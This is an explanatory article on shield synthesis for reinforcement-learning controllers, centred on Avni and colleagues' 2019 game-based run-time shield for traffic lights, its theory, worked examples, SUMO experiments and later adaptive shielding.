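# "Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games" (Avni et al., 2019)

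## Shields before 2019: overriding a controller to keep it safe

A shield is a small device that sits between a controller and the system it controls and can replace the controller's commands before they take effect. In *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019) showed how to compute a shield that weighs the running cost of the system behaving badly against the running cost of interfering with the controller. Earlier shields only enforced fixed safety rules, and the 2019 method grew out of the way researchers computed those shields.

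### The basic terms, at one road junction

At a junction where a north–south road crosses an east–west road, the system under control, called the plant, is the junction with its roads and cars. The controller reads the plant's state at each step, for instance how many cars are waiting on each approach, and issues a command, either green for north–south or green for east–west. In the 2019 paper, the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Predicting what such a network will do by examining its internals is very hard, so the paper treats it as a black box and considers only the commands it issues.

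Real traffic is too detailed to compute with, so the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. For the junction, a state can be the lengths of the north, east, south and west queues, with any length above 5 treated as 5. Suppose the state is (3, 5, 2, 0) and the command is green for north–south. One car leaves the north queue and one leaves the south queue, which gives (2, 5, 1, 0). Then a new car arrives on each approach independently with probability 1/2, so there are sixteen equally likely patterns of arrivals, and the pattern determines the next state.

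*Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definitions of two kinds of requirement on the plant. A safety property, such as "the two roads never have green together", rules out some bad event. Once both lights have been green, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. A liveness property, such as "every waiting car eventually gets a green light", requires that something good eventually happen. No finite history can violate it, because a driver who has waited for an hour may still get a green light in the next minute.

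### A trusted controller in reserve

The idea of guarding a controller that nobody can verify is older than shields. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes an architecture he named Simplex. According to Crenshaw (2008), it switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one.

Sha later explained the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that Bubble Sort, a slow program, is correct, but cannot prove anything about a much faster program. They can still use the faster one if a small verified routine supervises it. The routine lets the program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then quickly checks that the output is in order. If the output is out of order or late, Bubble Sort sorts the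 items instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, even if the fast program is faulty.

It is often impossible to check whether a command to a physical plant is correct. Sha's system therefore accepts a command if it would leave the plant in a condition that the simple controller can keep stable, and rejects it otherwise. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

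The system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the plant back. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, gives the example of a car that brakes just before a wall and still crashes. The system must therefore switch at the edge of a "recovery region" that is smaller than the set of permitted states. Such designs are now called runtime assurance, and engineers have used them for robots and drones. They require someone to build a trusted fallback controller.

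### How a safety shield works

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) replaced the reserve controller with a corrective device, called a shield, computed automatically from the safety rules alone. The method was intended for hardware too complex to verify. A shield had to guarantee correctness, meaning that the combined system never breaks the rules, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible.

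Their running example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road, with three rules. The two roads may never have green at the same time. Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. Correctness alone is not enough, because a device that always showed red to both roads would obey all three rules.

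The first two rules need no memory, but the third depends on what the lights showed a moment ago. So the designers write the rules as a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that follows the system as it runs and moves to an error state when the system breaks a rule. The automaton for the traffic rules has three permitted states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and the error state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shielding to learned controllers and added a model of the plant. For safety, the model only has to list the plant's possible responses, not their probabilities.

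1. Combine the safety automaton with the model. A position in the combined machine is a pair: where the rules stand, and where the plant stands.
2. Treat the result as a game. In each round the environment picks the next observation of the plant, and the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never reaches an error state.
3. Find the winning region W, the set of positions from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The standard procedure starts with all safe positions and deletes any position where some observation leaves no action that stays inside the set. Each deletion may expose others, so it repeats until nothing more drops out.
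4. Build the shield from W. If the controller proposes action *a* and *a* leads to a position in W, the shield passes it on. Otherwise the shield substitutes some action that does lead to W. There always is one, because of how step 3 constructed the set.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To reduce wear on the valve, each new setting must stay in place for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 positions. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the controller proposes to open the valve. Opening it breaks no rule at that moment, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres may flow in and none out, so the tank may overflow. This position is outside W, so the shield blocks the command,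 as it does at any level above 93 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, with no inflow. As in Foo's example of the car and the wall, the shield has to act early, but here an algorithm finds the point at which it must do so.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the real tank could take in 3 litres a second, a limit of 93 would be too high, and the shield could not detect the error. Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argued that it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

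When several corrections are safe, the choice among them still affects how long the shield has to interfere. Könighofer and colleagues show this with two shields for the traffic lights at a crossroads. The two roads may never have green at the same time, and both lights must be red before green switches from one road to the other. In step 2 of the example, the controller wrongly turns both lights green.

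| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | both red | both green | road 1 green | road 1 green | both red |
| Shield A | both red | road 2 green | both red | road 1 green | both red |
| Shield B | both red | both red | road 1 green | road 1 green | both red |

Shield A's correction is right only if the controller was going to serve road 2. It wasn't, so the shield has to override a second, reasonable command to recover from its own correction. Shield B changes one command and then matches the controller again. Bloem and colleagues require that a shield deviate for at most *k* steps in a row after an error, and their program searches for the smallest *k* that works. They tested such a shield on a traffic-light controller with two planted bugs. One occasionally switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, and the other left the farm road green when an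 emergency vehicle came. In the fifteen-step run that they print, the shield changed only two outputs, one for each bug.

The effort of computing such a shield can grow exponentially with the size of the safety automaton, but it does not depend on the controller. This is a large part of the appeal, since the automaton for a few traffic light rules stays small however many sensors and layers the controller has.

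### Before or after the controller's choice

The shields described so far act after the controller has chosen an action, which Alshiekh and colleagues call post-posed shielding. They also describe preemptive shielding, in which the shield gives the learner a list of all actions that lead to W at each step, and the learner picks one. Preemptive shields suit a learner that can accept such a list. Könighofer and colleagues proposed them for human operators planning drone missions, along with explanations of why an action is off the list. A post-posed shield doesn't require the controller to accept a list, so it works with a finished network that no longer learns and was not designed for a shield. The 2019 paper addresses this situation.

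When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action during training, designers must choose what reward to assign to the action the learner proposed. They can assign a penalty or the reward that the replacement action received. Using the replacement's reward does not train the learner to avoid unsafe proposals. A penalty does not guarantee that such proposals disappear either, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

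In the AAAI 2018 version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues tested the post-posed shield on, among other things, a simulated car learning to drive clockwise around a block. The car moved 3 pixels per step in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step, and had eight sensors that triggered within 60 pixels of a wall. The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. It received a reward for moving clockwise and a penalty for crashing, which also restarted the car. The shield enforced one rule, that the car must not hit a wall, and took 2 seconds to compute. Without the shield, the car improved over training but was still crashing at the end. With it, the car never crashed and learned faster. The theory guarantees the absence of crashes if the model is right, but not the faster learning, which is an empirical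 finding from small simulated tasks.

### When no single command is a mistake

All these shields apply a yes-or-no test at each step. Könighofer and colleagues call an output wrong if the system could still guarantee safety before it but the environment can force a violation after it, which means that the output takes the play out of W. This definition gives "interfere only on an error" an exact meaning for safety.

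The good event required by a liveness property may always still happen later, so a shield that intervenes only when it must will never intervene. For this reason, Könighofer and colleagues aimed only for shields that preserve the liveness of a controller that already has it.

A goal such as a low average waiting time raises a similar problem. If cᵢ is the number of cars waiting at step i, the long-run average is the limit of (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n as n grows. A poor command that adds 50 to the sum before the queues recover adds only 50/n to the average, which tends to zero. No single command is therefore an error by this measure, although a controller that keeps making the same poor choice can bring the city to a standstill. There is also no winning region to defend, because the queues in the junction model can drain from any state, so the best possible average is always still attainable.

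A shield that steps in whenever its model rates a different command higher has become the controller, and probably a worse one, because it works from four capped queue lengths while the network receives full counts and waiting times. The designer needs a penalty for interfering, to weigh against the penalty for letting a mediocre command through. Avni and colleagues add this penalty and compute the best balance by solving a game between controller and shield.

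They wanted such a shield because learned controllers have three problems. First, training gives no worst-case guarantee, so a network may do well on average but still fail badly in some situations. In an April talk, *Shield Synthesis for AI*, Könighofer (2019) gave the example of a farm road that never gets a green light under a controller trained to minimise total waiting time. Second, performance can also drop in conditions that the training did not cover, as when a network trained on evenly spread traffic meets the rush hour. Third, every new feature requires retraining. To give buses priority, for example, a city has to retrain the whole network, which is slow and expensive and may disrupt behaviour unrelated to buses.

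## The 2019 method: a game between controller and shield

To compute a shield with the 2019 method, a designer supplies a small model of the plant, a score for the plant's behavior, a score for how much the shield interferes, and a number for the relative weight of the two scores. The computation happens once, in advance, and produces a table. At run time the shield only looks up commands in that table.

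### What happens at each step

Avni and colleagues write the run-time system as a loop:

1. The controller reads the plant's full state and proposes a command γ. It may use the whole history of the run.
2. A fixed mapping reduces the full state to an abstract state, for example by cutting off long queues.
3. The shield takes the abstract state, the proposal γ and its own memory, and returns a command γ′ together with an updated memory.
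4. The plant carries out γ′, which may or may not equal γ.
5. The history records γ′, so what the controller reads later is the command that took effect.

### The model of the junction

The abstraction is the Markov decision process from the junction example, with the lengths of the north, east, south and west queues each capped at k. This gives (k + 1)⁴ states, or 1,296 for k = 5. A larger k brings the model closer to the real road but adds states. The two actions are NS (green for north–south) and EW (green for east–west).

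The designer can also change the arrival probabilities. Avni and colleagues model a rush hour on the north–south road by giving each direction its own probability and raising those for north and south above 0.5. If these two are 0.8 and the others stay at 0.5, the chance that cars arrive from north and south only is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16, compared with 0.0625 when all four probabilities are 0.5.

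### Two scores

Both scores are weighted automata. A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine with a cost on each transition. It reads a run one step at a time, and the value of the run is the long-run average of the costs. (A running average need not settle down, so the formal definition uses the limit inferior, the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.)

The behavioural score is a penalty that depends on the abstract state and the command that took effect. Avni and colleagues give several examples for the junction. One sets the penalty to the length of the longest queue. Another, which they use in most of their experiments, sets it to the imbalance |(N + S) − (E + W)|, where the letters are queue lengths. In the state (4, 1, 4, 2), the first penalty is 4 and the second is |(4 + 4) − (1 + 2)| = 5. To give buses priority, the designer can use a smaller abstraction that records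 only whether a bus is waiting on each approach, and penalise breaking the rule that a road with a bus gets green if the other road has none.

The interference score depends on the proposed command and the command that took effect. The basic version assigns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so its average is the fraction of steps at which the shield overrides the controller. A one-state automaton is enough for this. A two-state automaton can also record whether the shield changed the previous command, so the designer can assign 1 to a first override and 2 to each one that directly follows another. Three overrides in a row then add up to 5, while three isolated ones add up to 3, which favours short interventions.

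### The value of a shield

The trade-off weight λ, a number from 0 to 1, combines the scores. Write Int and Beh for the interference and behavioural scores of a run. The value of a shield is

val(shield) = sup over controllers χ of E[λ · Int + (1 − λ) · Beh]

The expectation E averages over the random arrivals. The supremum takes the worst case over all controllers χ, which can be any rules that choose a command based on the history of abstract states. Lower scores are better, so an optimal shield has the lowest possible value.

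The two extremes are easy to solve. If λ = 1, only interference is penalized, so a shield that never overrides the controller achieves the best possible value, 0. If λ = 0, overrides carry no penalty, so the shield can ignore the controller and run the lights itself.

When λ is between 0 and 1, its effect depends on the units of the scores. One override counts as much as an imbalance of λ/(1 − λ) cars for one step, which is one car when λ = 0.5. That value doesn't make the two scores equally important, because the basic interference score lies between 0 and 1, while the imbalance can reach 10 when k = 5.

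### The game

To find the best shield, Avni and colleagues set up a game between two players, the controller and the shield, with chance making the random moves. A position consists of the abstract state and the current states of both automata. In each round:

1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The shield keeps it or changes it, and the round's cost is λ times the interference cost plus (1 − λ) times the behavioural cost.
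3. Chance picks the next abstract state, with the probabilities in the model.

The controller maximises the expected long-run average of these costs and the shield minimises it. This is called a stochastic mean-payoff game. The shield's opponent is the controller, and the plant responds according to probabilities. In the game behind safety shields, the opponent chose the plant's responses and could always pick the worst one.

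Suppose the junction is in state (4, 1, 4, 2), λ is 0.5, and the controller proposes EW, which serves the shorter side. If the shield accepts this, the round costs 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Switching to NS adds 0.5 for the override, so the round costs 3. But the expected imbalance is then 3 instead of 7, which lowers the expected cost by 2 in the next round alone. The solution of the game takes all later rounds into account, whereas a shield that minimised only the current round's cost would never override the controller.

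Theorem 1 shows that, for any abstraction, any two weighted automata and any λ, the game has optimal memoryless strategies, which choose each move from the current position alone. It also shows that an optimal memoryless strategy for the shield player, used as a rule for answering commands, is an optimal shield, so no shield has a lower value, even one that remembers all past traffic. This shield needs to remember only the current state of each automaton, and with one-state automata it needs no memory.

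Avni and colleagues state the theorem without a proof. Its first part is a classical result, which Loff and Skomra (2024) trace to Dean Gillette in *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games*. Gillette showed in 1957 that players who move simultaneously may need memory to play a mean-payoff game optimally. He then introduced a version in which the players take turns, and claimed that memoryless strategies suffice there. His proof was wrong, but Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman corrected it in 1969. The result covers the shield game because the shield reads the controller's command before it responds, so the two take turns.

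### Finding the best strategy

With k = 5 and one-state automata, the shield has to answer at 2,592 positions, one for each pair of an abstract state and a proposed command. With two possible answers at each, there are 2²⁵⁹² memoryless strategies, far too many to compare one by one. Avni and colleagues use strategy iteration, which improves a single strategy step by step:

1. Start with any strategy for the shield, such as letting every command pass.
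2. Compute the controller's best reply. Because the shield's answers are now fixed, this is an ordinary one-player problem. Its solution gives the long-run average cost and also shows how much worse it is to be in one position than in another.
3. At each of the shield's positions, check whether a different answer would lead to a better result. If so, switch to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no switch helps.

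Each strategy is better than the last, so the procedure never repeats one. Since there are finitely many strategies, it eventually stops. The number of rounds can be exponential in the worst case, but Avni and colleagues note that it is usually small in practice.

Ronald Howard invented the method for one player in 1960, and Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp extended it to two-player mean-payoff games in 1966. *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff and perfect information* (2012) explains that their version requires every state to be reachable from every other, whatever strategies the players choose. The junction does not meet this condition. If the light is always green for EW, the north queue never gets shorter, so the plant cannot return to a state with a shorter one. Later versions of the algorithm work without the condition. Avni and colleagues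 cite Hoffman and Karp but do not discuss the condition. This does not affect Theorem 1, which holds however one finds the strategy.

### The table

The finished shield is a table with one entry for each combination of abstract state, automaton states and proposed command. With n₁ states in the abstraction, n₂ and n₃ states in the two automata, and |Γ| commands, the table has n₁ · n₂ · n₃ · |Γ| entries. For the junction with k = 5, this is 1,296 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2,592. The interference score that doubles the penalty for repeated overrides has two states, which doubles the table to 5,184 entries. The simple bus abstraction has 16 states, so its table has 32 entries.

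The paper reports that the shields in its experiments have 2,592 entries and use k = 6. Under its definitions, k = 6 allows seven lengths per queue, which gives 7⁴ × 2 = 4,802 entries. A size of 2,592 matches k = 5, so one of the two numbers is probably a mistake.

Looking up an entry takes almost no time, but the table grows quickly with the number of queues. A single shield for two junctions, with eight queues and four joint commands, would need 1,296² × 4 entries, or about 6.7 million. Avni and colleagues compute a shield for one junction and put a copy at each junction.

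### Why a single weighted cost?

A designer might prefer to keep the two scores separate and, for example, minimize imbalance while limiting overrides to 5% of steps. λ can't express such a limit, because it only sets how heavily each override is penalized. The designer has to compute shields for several values of λ and see how often each one interferes.

Avni and colleagues accepted this for three reasons. First, nobody knew a general algorithm for stochastic games with two separate objectives. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (2021) lists a general form of the problem with several long-run averages as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. In *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) settle several questions about games whose goals are to reach or avoid certain states, but write that many basic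 problems remain open.

The second reason was memory. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee et al., 2012) found that a player who must keep several long-run averages within limits may need infinite memory, even in a game without chance, so the player's strategy may not fit in any finite table.

The third reason was that λ can be read as a measure of how much the designer trusts the controller. The designer sets λ low for a poor controller, so that the penalty for interfering is small, and high for a good one, to discourage the shield from overriding its decisions.

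### A worked example

The values of two simple shields can be worked out by hand. The paper does not do this for any shield, so the arithmetic here is not from it. This example uses k = 5, the imbalance score, and a penalty of 1 per override.

The first shield never overrides the controller. If the controller always proposes EW, the north and south queues fill up and stay at 5 cars each. The east and west queues empty at every step except for newly arrived cars, which average one in total. The average imbalance is therefore 10 − 1 = 9. No controller can cause a higher average imbalance, because the side with the shorter queues has at least one newly arrived car on average. So this shield has value 9(1 − λ).

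The second shield always gives green to the side with more cars. Let D be the imbalance, the difference between the two sides. If we ignore empty and full queues, two cars leave the longer side at each step, and arrivals then change the difference by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected square of the next imbalance is (D − 2)² + 1 = D² − 4D + 5. Over a long run, the average of D² stays constant, so 4D averages 5 and D averages 1.25. The worst controller for this shield always proposes the shorter side, which forces an override at nearly every step, so the value is at most about λ + 1.25(1 − λ).

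| λ | Never override | Always serve the longer side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.01 |

The two values are equal when 7.75(1 − λ) = λ, so λ = 7.75/8.75, or about 0.89. The exact point is slightly higher, because the second shield does not need to override when the sides are level. The optimal shield may differ from both, but its value can't exceed the lower figure in each row.

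These values also limit the plant's average imbalance. Interference costs are never negative, so with the optimal shield the average imbalance is at most val/(1 − λ) under any controller. For λ = 0.5, this limit is about 1.13/0.5, or 2.25 cars. For λ = 0.95, it is 0.45/0.05, or 9 cars, which gives no protection because the worst controller causes the same imbalance without a shield.

By this arithmetic, an optimal shield still interferes at λ = 0.5, but the shields in the paper's first experiments stopped interfering there. A different scaling of the costs might explain the gap. For example, dividing the imbalance by its maximum of 10 lowers the break-even point to about 0.44.

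### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee applies to a long-run average in the abstraction. It holds for every controller but not for every sequence of arrivals, and it allows bad stretches if they are rare enough. It is therefore weaker than a safety shield's guarantee, which holds at every step.

Avni and colleagues assume nothing about how closely the abstraction matches the real plant, and write that the scores in the model "do not imply performance guarantees on the plant". The gap can be large. If 30 cars are waiting to the north of the junction, 30 to the south, and 5 each to the east and west, the abstract state is (5, 5, 5, 5). The real imbalance is 50, but in the shield's table the junction is perfectly balanced. The model also treats arrivals as independent from step to step, whereas a green light at one junction sends a group of cars to the next. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues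 (2020) point out in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* that with an inaccurate model, the shield may override good commands and make both scores worse.

Avni and colleagues call the assumption of an adversarial controller a "crude abstraction". A controller trained to shorten waiting times usually has much the same objective as the shield, and does not select commands to do the most damage. They defend the assumption by arguing that a learned controller might have bugs. It also works for a black-box controller, because a guarantee that holds against every controller requires no knowledge of how a particular one works.

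Treating the controller as an adversary affects which shield is optimal, and can make the shield interfere too much or too little. It may override a command that a competent controller would have made up for one step later. It may also fail to step in when an override would help. In the worked example with λ = 0.95, serving the longer side is a losing strategy because the adversary forces an override at almost every step. A real controller that is stuck might recover after one or two overrides, which would add almost nothing to the long-run average. Avni and colleagues left the cases between a hostile and a cooperative controller to future work. A year later, Pranger and colleagues replaced the adversary with a probabilistic model of the controller.

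## The traffic-light experiments of 2019

The guarantee in the 2019 paper holds only in the shield's small model and assumes the worst possible controller, so it doesn't show whether a shield helps an ordinary trained controller on more realistic roads. Avni and colleagues tested this in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), a program that simulates individual cars on a road network. They ran the same controllers with and without a shield and compared the traffic.

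### The controller and the shield

Most of the simulated road networks have two junctions with traffic lights, and one deep Q-network controls both. For each of the four directions at each junction, it receives the number of approaching cars and how long they have waited, for 16 inputs in total. It picks one of four joint commands, such as green for east–west at the first junction and north–south at the second.

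Training consisted of 100 rounds. In each round, new cars entered the network for 1,500 simulated seconds, and then the simulation ran for another 2,000 seconds without new cars. The full training simulated about 97 hours of traffic and took about 1.5 hours on an ordinary desktop computer. The goal was to keep both the number of waiting cars and their total waiting time low. Later rewards counted for less, and a reward 14 steps ahead counted about half as much as an immediate one.

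In most experiments, the shield's behavioural score was the imbalance between the two roads, and each override carried a penalty of 1. In the shield's model, cars arrived equally often from all four directions.

| | Controller | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | both junctions | one junction, with a copy at the other |
| Reads | 8 numbers per junction | 4 capped queue lengths and the proposed command |
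| Chooses among | 4 joint commands | 2 commands |
| Time to produce | about 1.5 hours | minutes |
| Size | about 3 MB | about 60 KB |

The paper's figures for the table size are inconsistent, so it is unclear whether the shields capped queues at 5 or 6 cars. Later timings do not settle the question. Pranger and colleagues ran the 2019 program on the same type of processor, and it took 4.7 seconds for a cap of 5, 14.3 seconds for 6 and 85 seconds for 7. The times for 5 and 6 are both shorter than the "order of minutes" in the original paper. The mistake probably matters little for the traffic results, since one more car per queue hardly changes what the shield can do.

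The controller is a bigger concern. Avni and colleagues call their training procedure simple, although they say it produces controllers that perform relatively well without a shield. A weak controller leaves more room for improvement, so the gains might be smaller with a better one. In *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding*, Deixelberger (2021) still listed tests on controllers trained with state-of-the-art reinforcement learning as future work.

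Avni and colleagues measured performance by the total waiting time of all cars in the simulated city. The shield's model contains queue lengths but no waiting times, so the shield does not minimise this total directly. They chose the imbalance score by judgement, expecting it to reduce waiting.

### Changing the penalty for interference

The first experiment varied only the trade-off weight λ, which sets how heavily each override counts. The traffic was similar to the training traffic, so there was no obvious need to override the controller.

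For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10% of the commands. When λ was small, the shield changed commands more often, and the cars waited longer than without a shield. Around λ = 0.4, they waited less than without a shield. From λ = 0.5 upwards, the shield never changed a command, so the result was the same as without it.

The poor result at small λ means that the trained network runs the lights better than the shield does. The gain at λ = 0.4 must therefore come from a small number of corrections to a controller that is usually right, rather than from replacing a bad controller with a better one. Deixelberger gives the plausible explanation that if the shield and the controller have similar goals, an override can also improve the controller's own result, especially in unusual situations.

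Still, this gain is the least certain of the paper's results. Cars arrive at random, so two runs with the same shield will differ. The paper plots the waiting times without error bars, and its text doesn't state the size of the gain or the number of runs. The value 0.4 also stood out among several that the authors tried, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the gain.

The shield also stopped interfering well below the worked example's break-even point. This may be because the scores were scaled differently. It may also be because the worked example assumes the worst possible controller, whereas a trained one may never let the queues reach a state where the shield would override it.

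Some later results suggest that 0.5 is not a typical threshold. Pranger and colleagues gave the two scores equal weight but set a penalty of 5, 7 or 9 for each override. This corresponds to λ between 0.83 and 0.9 with a penalty of 1, and their shields still overrode the controller. The comparison is loose, because they measured imbalance differently, allowed longer queues and did not treat the controller as an adversary. In Könighofer's talk from spring 2019, λ is instead the weight on behaviour, so 0.4 in the paper corresponds to 0.6 in the talk.

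### Rush hour

In the second experiment, Avni and colleagues kept the same controller, which had trained on evenly spread traffic, but greatly increased the traffic on the north–south road. They also changed the shield's score so that a car waiting on the north–south road counted for more than one on the east–west road. The shield now reduced waiting times for most values of λ below 0.7, and by more than in the first experiment.

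The higher limit makes sense because an override can prevent more cost when waiting cars carry a larger penalty, so it is worthwhile even at a higher λ.

Avni et al. could instead have raised the arrival probabilities for north and south in the shield's model, which is how they describe rush hour earlier in the paper. They preferred to change the penalties because, they report, this led to shorter waiting times in simulation. Könighofer's version of the experiment used a third design, in which the penalty was the length of the longest queue. Choosing a design by its simulated results is reasonable, but it makes the result look somewhat better than a first attempt in a new city would.

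The designers also knew which road would be busy. The experiment shows that a city can respond to a known change in traffic with a few minutes of computation and no retraining, but not how well the shield would work after an unexpected change.

### Controllers trained on different traffic

The third experiment comes closer to answering that question, because Avni and colleagues kept one shield from the first experiment, with λ = 0.4, and used it with controllers and traffic it was not designed for. In the simulated city, smaller farm roads meet an east–west main road at two junctions. Some cars only cross the city on the main road, and the rest also use the farm roads. The researchers trained controllers with the share of crossing traffic set to 0.65, 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, then tested each controller on all six shares, for a total of 36 combinations of controller and traffic.

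Without a shield, the controller trained at 0.9 did better than the one trained at 0.65 in every test, even when the share was 0.65. The paper presents this as an example of how unpredictable machine learning is. However, it does not mention repeated training runs, so the 0.65 controller may have come from an unlucky run.

With the shield, waiting times were consistently lower for these two controllers, and the authors report the same for the others. They also measured how much the choice of controller mattered. Let Perf(r, k) be the total waiting time when the controller trained at share r meets traffic with share k. For each k, the spread is

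spread(k) = max over r of Perf(r, k) − min over r of Perf(r, k)

As a made-up example, if the best of the six controllers leads to 50,000 seconds of waiting at k = 0.65 and the worst leads to 80,000, the spread is 30,000 seconds. In the experiments, the shield made the spread much smaller. Avni and colleagues conclude that, with a shield, the share a designer trains on makes little difference.

The smaller spread is convincing because the waiting times fell as well. A small spread is not good in itself. With λ = 0, the shield would run the lights alone and the spread would be close to zero, because the controllers' proposals would hardly matter, but the first experiment suggests that the cars would wait longer. The spread also depends only on the best and the worst controller, so a shield can shrink it a lot by improving the results of one very bad controller.

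The shield's model assumed equal traffic from all directions, but up to 90% of the simulated traffic stayed on the main road. The shield still helped, which is probably the paper's best evidence for shields as a general safeguard.

### A light that stayed red

Avni and colleagues also tested a controller whose training had too little variety. It performed well for about half of the simulation. Then the light on the main road turned red and stayed red, and traffic in the whole city stopped. A tester could easily have missed this bug, because finding it requires the right traffic and a long enough simulation.

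With a shield computed as in the previous experiment, traffic kept flowing, and the shield changed only 20 commands in the whole run. The paper does not explain why so few were enough. A likely reason is that once the main road is blocked, its queues grow longer than any the network was trained on, and the network may keep issuing the same bad command. A few green lights would shorten the queues and bring the network's inputs back into a range it handles well.

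The paper's introduction describes this kind of result as adding "worst-case guarantees on liveness". The experiment shows a recovery in simulation, which can't prove such a guarantee, but the theory partly provides one. In the worked example's model, a light that always favours one road leads to an average imbalance of 9 cars. With λ = 0.4 and no rescaling of the scores, an optimal shield keeps the average below about 2 cars under any controller, so no shielded controller in this model can keep a busy road on red forever.

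The shield can still leave a single car waiting. Suppose one car waits in the north queue and one in the east queue. Because both roads have the same number of cars waiting and the model treats all directions alike, both commands are equally good. An override would incur a penalty and gain nothing, so the shield keeps whatever command the controller proposes. If the controller always gives green to east–west, and another car replaces each one that leaves the east queue, the driver in the north queue waits forever and the shield never intervenes. This endless run of arrivals is practically impossible in the model, because new cars would soon join the north queue too, but on a real farm road at night they might not.

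Avni and colleagues mention that they could instead have computed a shield for the rule "each direction eventually gets a green light". A timer that forces a change after two minutes of red would also have gotten this light unstuck. They do not compare the shield with such a timer or any other simple rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit requires solving a game.

### Buses and local queues

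In the remaining experiments, the shield has a goal that the controller lacks. The first gives priority to buses. It uses a more detailed model than the simple bus abstraction described above, recording the bus's position in each queue in the order north, east, south, west. In the state (0, 3, 0, 1), one bus is third in line in the east and another is first in the west. The penalty is the sum of the positions, here 4. If east–west gets green, the western bus leaves and the eastern one moves up to second place, so the penalty falls to 2. The model also includes the chance that other vehicles join the queues between buses.

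As expected, the buses waited less when λ was small, and traffic as a whole waited longer. A higher λ weakened both effects, so a city could use λ to set how much priority buses get. Deixelberger's point about goals applies in reverse here, since overrides are likely to worsen the controller's own results when the shield and the controller have very different goals. In this case, the designer deliberately accepts worse results for traffic as a whole so that buses wait less.

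According to the paper's abstract, shields can give priority to emergency vehicles, but the experiment covers only buses. Giving buses priority most of the time improves the average, which is what the city wants, but an ambulance needs priority every time. A shield that minimises a long-run average may sometimes make an ambulance wait, so a safety shield suits that task better.

The last experiment concerns fairness between roads in a city with four junctions. A controller that minimises total waiting time may neglect a small road. For example, keeping 3 cars waiting for a minute adds 180 seconds to the total, while stopping 20 cars for 10 seconds adds 200. Without a shield, queues built up in parts of the city. Shields that penalise imbalance, computed as in the first experiment, prevented this. The method also scaled easily to the larger city because, although the controller now has 16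 joint commands, each shield still handles one junction and chooses between two commands.

For this experiment, Avni and colleagues report the number of waiting cars, not the total waiting time that the controller was trained to minimise. Shortening the local queues may therefore have made drivers elsewhere wait longer, as it did in the experiment with buses.

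## What later work changed, 2020 to 2026

The 2019 shield treats its controller as an opponent and uses a fixed model of the traffic. A year later, Stefan Pranger, Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, three of the paper's authors, changed both features with three new co-authors. Their adaptive shield re-estimates its model while the traffic lights are running.

### Probabilities instead of an opponent

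Pranger and colleagues add the controller's proposed command to the junction's state, alongside the four queue lengths. The shield picks the command that takes effect, and the model then gives a probability for each combination of new queue lengths and next proposal. Only the shield still makes choices, so the two-player game becomes an ordinary MDP.

The program estimates the probabilities by counting. In the example, each queue can grow by one car, shrink by one or stay the same in a step, which allows 3⁴ = 81 combinations of queue lengths. With two proposals, there are 162 possible next states. For each state and shield command, the program keeps 162 counts, which all start at 1, so each next state initially has an estimated probability of 1/162. After each observation, the program multiplies all 162 counts by a discount factor below 1, then adds 1 to the count of the state that occurred.

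Suppose the queues are (1, 1, 2, 2), the controller proposes green for north–south, and the shield does not change the proposal. In the next state, the queues are (0, 0, 2, 2) and the proposal is the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, the count for this outcome becomes 1.9 and the other 161 counts fall to 0.9. The new estimate for the outcome is 1.9/(161 × 0.9 + 1.9), or about 0.013, roughly double the old estimate.

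Discounting lets the model follow changes in traffic, because old observations gradually lose weight. The experiments used a factor of 0.3, which makes them lose weight very quickly. In the example, after five visits to the same state with the same command and five different outcomes, the latest outcome would have an estimated probability of 55%. Pranger and colleagues tried other factors and saw only minor differences in waiting times, though they say a general conclusion would need more experiments.

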